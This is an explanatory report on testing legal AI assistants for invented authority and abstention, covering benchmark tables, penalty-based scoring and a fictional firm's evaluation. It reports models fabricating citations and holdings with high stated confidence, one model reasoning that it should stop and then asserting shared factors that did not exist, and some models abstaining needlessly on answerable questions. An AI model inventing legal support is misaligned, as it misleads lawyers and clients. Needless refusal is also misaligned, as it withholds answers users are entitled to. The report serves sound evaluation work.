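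| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 43.7 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 49.5 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 41.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 58.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 31.4 |
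| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 12.3 |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the questions it could have answered. Gemini was better at distinguishing questions that had a right holding from those that didn't. Results for Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir tested separately, show why the wrong-choice rate is not enough on its own. Before any extra training, it chose a wrong holding in 21.8% of the questions without a right one, fewer than Jev, but abstained on 58.1% of the questions that had one. After training on 10,000 labelled questions, its wrong-choice rate rose to 38.1% and its abstention rate on answerable questions fell to 7.2%, both close to Gemini's. So training can teach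 a model to notice a missing holding, at least in the question format used in training.

A decision model's rate also depends on how probable "none" must be before the model abstains, a threshold the user can set. When pplx-decider's threshold is set so that it falsely abstains as often as Gemini does, it chooses a wrong holding in 42.3% of the questions without a right one, down from 56.5%.

Asking a generative model how sure it is works less well. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna rated its confidence in each answer. On questions with no correct holding, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Abstaining whenever confidence was below 90% removed many of the wrong choices, but an evaluator needs labelled questions to find a threshold that works.

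The models may have been helped by remembering the published cases, which they could not do with a law firm client's unpublished contract. Given only the citation and the five original options, Gemini chose the right holding 74% of the time. When Demir replaced the names and citations with fictitious ones, the ten models' accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they mostly didn't need to recognise the case. But these checks covered only questions with the right holding on the list, and memory may still have helped when it was missing. A model that remembers what *Bernal* decided can use that to reject option C.

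Most of the generative models Demir tested were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning. The 38% to 86% range is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

### Precedents with nothing in common

Models can also fail to stop when instructed to. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) had eight models argue trade secret disputes. The researchers described each case by its factors, which are standard facts that favour one side. For example, an employee's promise not to disclose the secret favours the plaintiff, and disclosure in a public forum favours the defendant. A lawyer argues from a precedent by pointing to the factors it shares with the current case.

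Each model received a current case and two precedents, and had to write an argument for the plaintiff, a reply for the defendant and a rebuttal for the plaintiff. The first instruction, marked as important, was that if the current case shared no factors with the precedents, the model should say so and stop.

For the abstention test, the researchers generated 30 sets of cases with no shared factors:

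| Model | Stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 |

Together, the models stopped in 66 of 240 attempts, or 27.5%. The task needed little legal judgement, since a model only had to compare short lists. In one attempt, the DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then wrote an argument claiming that the current case and a precedent shared two factors.

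The prompt may have encouraged the models to argue, because it included a worked example of a complete argument but no example of stopping. The researchers also list replies that declined in the wrong words as errors, though these were rare. All eight models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. GPT-4o's result shows that a model could follow the instruction without refusing everything, since its arguments mentioned 85% of the factors in the input when the cases did share factors.

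When models argued from cases that shared no factors, where they should have abstained, most of the factors they cited were still in the input. Zhang and colleagues scored this by dividing the number of invented factors by the number in the input and subtracting the result from one. Scores ranged from 85% to 99%. GPT-4o's 99% is probably largely due to its 26 abstentions, since a reply that abstains cites no factors. The three models that never abstained scored 85% to 88%, compared with 92% to 97% on cases that did share factors, so they invented more when there was no basis for an argument.

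An answer can have a low unsupported-claim rate and still fail a trap question. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o argued for the plaintiff by citing invasive techniques and deception. A judge model would mark those claims as supported because both factors were in the current case. But neither precedent shared these factors, so the argument had no basis.

### Questions that assume a false rule

The results of early tests of false premises in law depend heavily on what counts as a correct reply. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about real American cases without giving them any documents. Some questions were about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and others were about when the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it never overruled.

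In questions about Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 69% of the time for dissents and 53% of the time for overrulings. Google's PaLM 2 accepted at least 99% of both, and Meta's Llama 2 accepted fewer than 3% of either. But in many of the questions about dissents, Llama 2 rejected the premise by stating that a real case or judge did not exist. Dahl and colleagues counted these replies as successes and used a separate test to record the mistake. They also counted abstentions as non-hallucinations in their main tests, although abstentions were rare. The models are long obsolete, but a test that accepts any denial would still give high scores to a model that rejects false premises for the wrong reasons.

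*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* gives newer results for systems that search documents. One of its questions is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR contains no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

The system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 made no errors on the benchmark's false-premise questions, but only eight of these were about the GDPR and five about Luxembourg's civil code. An outside legal expert supplied 142 questions, and on the false-premise ones the same system erred in 8 of 26 answers about the GDPR (31%) and 10 of 31 about the civil code (32%).

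Zero errors in eight questions is compatible with a true error rate as high as 37%, and zero in five with a rate as high as 52%, so neither result alone conflicts with the later ones. Getting both would be unlikely, with a probability below 1%, if the true rates were 31% and 32%. The expert's questions were probably harder for this system. But it is also the only one of the eight systems with two perfect scores, and the best of eight results is usually partly due to luck. The larger samples are still small, with 95% intervals of about 17% to 50% for the GDPR and 19% to 50% for the civil code.

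The published percentages allow a comparison with the expert's other questions. The table shows the share of answers with an error:

| Search and model | GDPR: false premise (26) | GDPR: other (45) | Civil code: false premise (31) | Civil code: other (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword, Llama 3 | 54% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 23% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 31% | 18% | 32% | 35% |
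| E5, Llama 3 | 31% | 22% | 55% | 18% |
| E5, GPT-4 | 12% | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 23% | 16% | 39% | 15% |

The paper concludes that false-premise questions are especially difficult, which is reasonable for the GDPR but less certain for the civil code. On the GDPR, all six systems did worse on these questions, although the results are not independent because every system answered the same 26 questions. On the civil code, only two systems did much worse, and both used E5, the embedding search.

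These rates also don't show how often a system accepted the false premise. An answer counts as an error if it contains at least one hallucinated claim, whatever the claim is about. A system could correctly reject the premise about the public registry, add one unsupported detail about record-keeping, and still be counted as wrong. This scoring rule may partly explain why GPT-4 did better than the newer GPT-5. With E5 on the civil code, GPT-4 averaged 3.0 claims per answer across all the expert's questions and GPT-5 averaged 4.9, which gave GPT-5 more chances to make an error. An evaluator should record separately whether each answer corrects the premise.

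### Other ways for authority to be missing

The main objection to the CaseHOLD test is that swapping one holding for another covers only one kind of missing authority. Demir acknowledges this and mentions authority that has been overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist, each of which gives a model different clues.

In CaseHOLD, the clue is a mismatch between the passage and the options. An overruled case may show no mismatch, because the clue is in a later decision, which the search may not return. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested an easier version in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, giving models the full later decision and asking which earlier case or cases it had overruled. The test used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases.

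Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly and GPT-5 71%. These figures slightly understate how many overruled cases the models found, because a reply that named only one of two overruled cases counted as wrong. GPT-5's accuracy was 82% for decisions since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882, of which there were only 17. Even when given the overruling decision, these models often failed to identify what it had overruled. An assistant that retrieves only the old case has even less information. An evaluator can test for this by keeping both decisions in the collection and checking whether the assistant finds and uses the later one.

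*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) provides the best comparison for rules that a statute doesn't contain. Three models had to name, from memory, the article of the GDPR or Saudi Arabia's data protection law that governs a given matter. The prompt let them reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure. Usage limits on the free services cut the planned 720 responses to 372.

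| Question | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: no article contains the rule | 56 | 89% correctly named no article |
| Saudi law: no article contains the rule | 62 | 50% correctly named no article |
| Saudi law: the deadline is only in separate regulations | 9 | 67% named an article anyway |
| Saudi law: content of a repealed article | 4 | 50% described it as if it applied |
| Either law: yes-or-no question suggesting the wrong article | 52 | 19% accepted the suggestion |

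The third and fourth rows are subsets of the second. They contain only nine and four responses, too few to show whether regulations or repeals cause more errors. The evidence for a gap between the two laws is stronger. When no article answered the question, the same models with the same instructions correctly named none far more often for the GDPR than for the Saudi law, probably because they had learned the GDPR well enough to detect what it leaves out. When a question did have an answer, they named the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time, but the right Saudi one only 7% to 40%. Results on the GDPR may therefore not carry over to less familiar law.

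Some questions asked which Saudi article grants a right that the GDPR contains but the Saudi law doesn't, such as the right to move one's data to another company. In 15 responses to these questions, the models never gave the GDPR's article number. When they made up an answer, they cited a real Saudi article on another subject. This error would be hard to spot, because a lookup would confirm that the article exists.

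The models' stated confidence was also high when they were wrong. Alrajeh reports an average of 91% for fabricated citations, the same as GPT-6 Luna's for wrong holdings.

The deadlines in the separate regulations are the closest match to a document missing from a firm's collection, because the rule is real but exists somewhere else. A model that attaches a real 72-hour deadline to the wrong article gets the deadline right but makes up its source. A lawyer would still have to correct the citation, but the client would not miss the deadline. By contrast, a made-up duty could lead the client to do unnecessary work, and relying on an overruled precedent could lose the case.

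The scoring counts both "no such article" and "unsure" as correct, so it does not distinguish denying the premise from abstaining. A model that barely knows the Saudi law has little basis for saying that an article does not exist. An assistant with search could check whether it does, because the law has only 43 articles and the system could give the model all of them.

### Choosing an option and writing an answer

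A model that fails the CaseHOLD test has attached a real holding to the wrong case, not made up law. This error resembles the misrepresented cases in Charlotin's database. The test's format prevents the model from inventing a case, giving a warning, or asking to see the text of *Bernal*. A written answer allows all three, so the error rate for written answers could be higher or lower.

Without a list of options, models may do much worse. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on recalling case citations without documents. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time, naming specific authorities that were wrong or overlapped little with the right ones. The right authorities did exist, so the test measures poor recall as well as unwillingness to abstain. The results are a warning about chatbots that answer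 from memory, but an assistant with a working search doesn't have to recall citations.

When models do receive documents, they can abstain more often in written answers than they did on CaseHOLD. Franzone and colleagues' four models abstained on 74% of the questions when they received the passages closest to the missing ones. Demir's six generative models chose "none" on an average of only 34% of the questions that had no right holding. The studies used different models and tasks, so the answer format can't explain the whole gap. But a question about a missing rule is probably easier to decline than one that offers five plausible holdings and asks which one a judge had in mind.

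Giving a model the option to abstain can also cause errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study of overruled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the case that a decision had overruled 173 times out of 236. When they gave it the name of the overruled case and asked it to confirm the overruling with "true", "false" or "unknown", it confirmed only 100 and answered "unknown" for 131. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings. Gemini had correctly identified most of these cases when it had to name them, so many of its abstentions were probably unnecessary.

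Letting models say "I don't know" has a similar drawback in open questions. El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, gave small models this option when asking them about cases and legislation. With example questions in the prompt, the share of answers that were correct rose from 63% to 81% for SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts. But SaulLM declined 40% of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 63% to 49%.

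A firm should therefore not read Demir's 38% to 86% as the rate at which its assistant will invent law. CaseHOLD is better suited to comparing models that check whether a citation matches a holding, since that task also has a fixed set of answers. For a research assistant, the traps should call for written answers and include overruled cases and rules that exist only in another document, with a separate score for each kind.

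## Scoring a legal assistant on both measures: a worked example

A firm that tests two assistants may find that one invents more answers and the other refuses to answer more questions. To choose between them, the firm has to decide how many unnecessary refusals it would accept to prevent one invented answer. Researchers disagree about how to set this number. Some would state a penalty for wrong answers in every test question, even if its size is arbitrary. Others would leave the choice to the lawyers who bear the consequences.

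### Why neither measure can stand alone

Imagine three assistants that each face 140 questions the documents answer and 60 traps. The first refuses every question. The second pastes in the passage that best matches the question and adds nothing. The third always answers, using the passages where they help and its memory where they don't. Their scores might look like this:

| Assistant | Unsupported-claim rate | Traps: correct abstentions | Answerable questions answered correctly |
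|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Undefined (no claims) | 100% | 0% |
| Copies a passage | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Answers freely | 12% | 0% | 90% |

The first assistant has a perfect trap score but is useless. The second makes no unsupported claims, because every word comes from a document, but it never abstains. If a lawyer asks for the notice period in a contract that has none, it might paste in the payment clause. The third makes the most unsupported claims and fails every trap, but a test of accuracy on answerable questions would rank it first.

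*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) scores answerable and unanswerable questions separately for this reason. In half of its multiple-choice questions, the only correct option was "I don't know / none of the above". One set of questions covered Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. On this set, a strongly worded instruction to abstain when unsure raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 32.8% to 62.2%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 48.0% to 38.4%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one.

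### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers optimise models for such scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search fails to find an answer.

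*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives an example. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, even though it gave wrong answers almost four times as often.

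Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

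Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the penalty stated in the prompt. All four abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so refusing every question would have earned a higher score. Newer models have replaced these four, so a firm would need to repeat the test on the model it uses.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. They prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary threshold openly. That makes sense for a public leaderboard, but a law firm knows more about its users and can choose a penalty that fits its work.

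### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Later tests suggest that models often respond to the invitation to abstain more than to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

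The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't judge their own answers. To check this, Moon gave them a candidate answer together with its probability of being correct, and they still barely responded to the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result. As the stated penalty rose, the models' stated confidence stayed flat, as it should have, because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. But the models failed to abstain more often, and their scores on hard benchmarks turned negative.

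Training can improve this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The usual training method generates several replies to one question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. If a group contains only two outcomes, such as correct and wrong, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a wrong answer has the same effect on training whether the penalty is 1 point or 9.

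He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased their small model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. It also increased the model's accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was true, adjusted the estimates using labelled answers, and accepted only answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. But when Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than giving the model an "I abstain" option. A firm using this method should therefore adjust the estimates on questions like its own.

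Adding "abstain unless you are 90% sure" to an assistant's prompt may increase abstention without enforcing a 90% standard. The firm can test this by running the same questions with several thresholds.

### The price of a wrong citation

In the multiple-choice test of missing court holdings, Demir gives each wrong citation a cost of k and each unnecessary review a cost of 1:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews.

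An unnecessary review is a question that the system passes to a lawyer even though the right holding was on the list. If the system would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly, k equals Kalai and colleagues' penalty, t/(1 − t). A k of 10 then means that the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds about 91%.

The weighting can reverse a ranking. On the version of the test with missing holdings, the decision model pplx-decider was correct on 73.1% of questions and its rival Jev on 63.9%. But Jev made fewer wrong citations, so its weighted penalty, calculated from the published rates, is lower once k exceeds about 2.2.

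Demir also tested a second model as a check on the first. The system accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the question for review. On 3,720 questions, the results were:

| | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
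| Gemini with the check | 9.4% | 12.7% | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

Per 100 questions, the check prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews, so it is worth using once k exceeds 9.7/9.0, or about 1.1. The check adds about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

No one has measured k for legal work, as far as Demir knows, and the values 1, 5 and 10 are illustrative. A firm could estimate its own k from time records by comparing the time an unnecessary review takes to look up an authority with the time needed to discover a wrong citation and redo the research. The estimate would also include any sanction or harm to the client if nobody discovers the mistake. An exact value isn't necessary here, because the check is worthwhile even if a wrong citation is only slightly worse than an unnecessary review. The exact value would matter more for stricter policies. At k = 10, the best policy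 for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a lawyer and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

The break-even point also depends on the mix of questions. In this test, 31% of questions had no right holding, and these accounted for about two-thirds of Gemini's wrong citations. If every question had a right holding, k would have to be at least about 1.5, by the published rates, for the check to be worthwhile.

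### An invented evaluation from start to finish

The firm, contracts and results in this example are all fictional.

A firm wants to test an assistant that answers questions about service contracts. Its lawyers draft 40 contracts for the test and never publish them. They write 140 questions that the contracts answer and 60 traps, which the contracts don't answer. For 25 traps, they delete the relevant clause and every passage that repeats it. For 20, they change a fact so that the nearest clause no longer applies. The other 15 ask about later amendments that aren't in the collection. The lawyers pair each trap with an answerable question of the same form, and one of them searches the whole collection to confirm that no trap has an answer.

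The firm writes down its scoring rules before running the test so that it can't pick rules that favour an assistant it already prefers. Several chunks may together support a claim if they come from the same contract. An inference at the end of a reply counts as a claim. A reply that denies the amendment exists doesn't count as an abstention.

The firm then puts each question to the assistant in a new conversation and saves the reply with the retrieved chunks. The assistant answers 129 of the 140 answerable questions. For simplicity, suppose that each answer contains eight claims, or 1,032 in total. Two lawyers label every claim independently and then settle their disagreements. At two minutes per claim, labeling takes each lawyer about 34 hours, but the firm doesn't have to correct for a judge model's errors.

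| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps: invented answers | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Traps: correct abstentions | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 80% |
| Answerable questions: false abstentions | 11 of 140 | 7.9% | 4% to 14% |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 24 of 129 | 18.6% | 13% to 26% |
| Unsupported claims | 62 of 1,032 | 6.0% | 3% to 9% |

On the remaining nine traps, the assistant denied the premise five times and guessed with a warning four times. The claim rate covers only the answerable questions, because including the traps would make it depend on how many traps the firm chose to write. The saved chunks show that the search missed the relevant clause for seven of the 11 false abstentions.

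The first four intervals use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions or answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If the assistant invents answers to nine of 60 traps (questions the documents do not answer), the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of invented answers is 8.1% to 26.1%. The true rate might be anywhere from about one trap in 12 to about one in four. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many traps.

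### Why claims need a different interval

Wilson's formula would give an interval of 4.7% to 7.6% for the 1,032 claims. This is too narrow because the formula treats the claims as independent, although errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

Suppose the 62 unsupported claims are spread over the 24 faulty answers like this:

| Unsupported claims in the answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 105 |
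| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |

Eight answers contain 40 of the 62 unsupported claims. If the firm had happened to leave out a few of those eight questions, the rate would have been much lower.

Resampling by question takes this into account. A program draws 140 questions at random from the original 140, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the unsupported-claim rate using all the claims from the answers to the drawn questions. It repeats this process 2,000 times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. That range is about 3.4% to 9.0%, nearly twice as wide as the first interval. The 1,032 claims therefore estimate the rate only about as precisely as 280 independent claims would.

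Demir and Moon both resample test items 2,000 times. If many questions concern the same contract, the firm should resample whole contracts, since one badly drafted clause could affect several answers. Repeated runs of the same trap should also be kept together, because asking each of the 60 traps five times produces 300 replies but still tests only 60 traps.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the firm tries a stricter prompt on the same questions. Invented answers fall from nine to four, and false abstentions rise from 11 to 25. The new prompt fixes seven of the nine invented answers but causes two new ones, so nine questions change in total. If the prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error. A split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

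Suppose the firm takes the figures at face value anyway and counts only these two kinds of error. Whether the new prompt is worth using then depends on how often real questions lack an answer:

| Share of real questions without an answer | Inventions prevented per 100 questions | False abstentions added per 100 questions | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the test | 2.5 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 9 | 10.8 |

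A test needs many unanswerable questions to measure the invented-answer rate, so their share of the test may differ from their share of the questions lawyers actually ask. The firm should therefore estimate the second share from its own research requests before it applies the cost formula.

### What zero failures prove

If an assistant fails no traps, its true failure rate can still be well above zero. An assistant with failure rate p passes all n traps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the traps are independent. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

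p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Traps, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger tests, 3/n is a good approximation. These are one-sided 95% bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, so its upper limit is higher, at 52% for five traps.

The search set-up in *Beyond Top-K* that passed all five of its traps could therefore still have a failure rate of 45%. A vendor that advertises "no hallucinations" after passing 60 traps has shown only that its failure rate is probably below 5% on traps of similar type and difficulty.

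### What the report must state

Another person can repeat the test only if the report identifies the whole system. It should give the exact model version, the test dates, the full prompt, the search method, the number of chunks and any limit on repeated searches. Kalai and colleagues list the model identifiers, the month of their queries, the default settings and the grading model, and they publish their code. If the vendor of a commercial assistant does not disclose some of these details, the firm should record the product version and date, and save every reply with the sources the assistant displayed.

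The report should also include or describe the documents as they stood on the test date, the governing law, and the method for building and checking each trap. It should give the scoring rules, including what counts as a claim, which text the labellers compared each claim with, and how they treated premise denials and warnings. If the firm changed a rule after seeing any results, it should say so. Moon fixed the main hypotheses and tests before grading and logged later changes with reasons.

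The report should explain who labelled the replies and how often the labellers agreed. If software labelled them, reporting its accuracy on random replies isn't enough. Moon's main grader matched the final human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies, but on only 86.7% of 60 replies where it had disagreed with a simpler grader.

A report should give counts as well as percentages, and state the unit of resampling and the number of runs per question. Readers can calculate the confidence interval from "nine of 60" but not from "15%", which could also mean three traps in 20. A spreadsheet with one row per question is better still, because readers can apply their own k or count premise denials differently.

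If a firm publishes every question, future models may learn the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, keeps a private set to detect this. The firm could likewise publish a few traps of each kind and share the rest only with testers who agree to keep them private.
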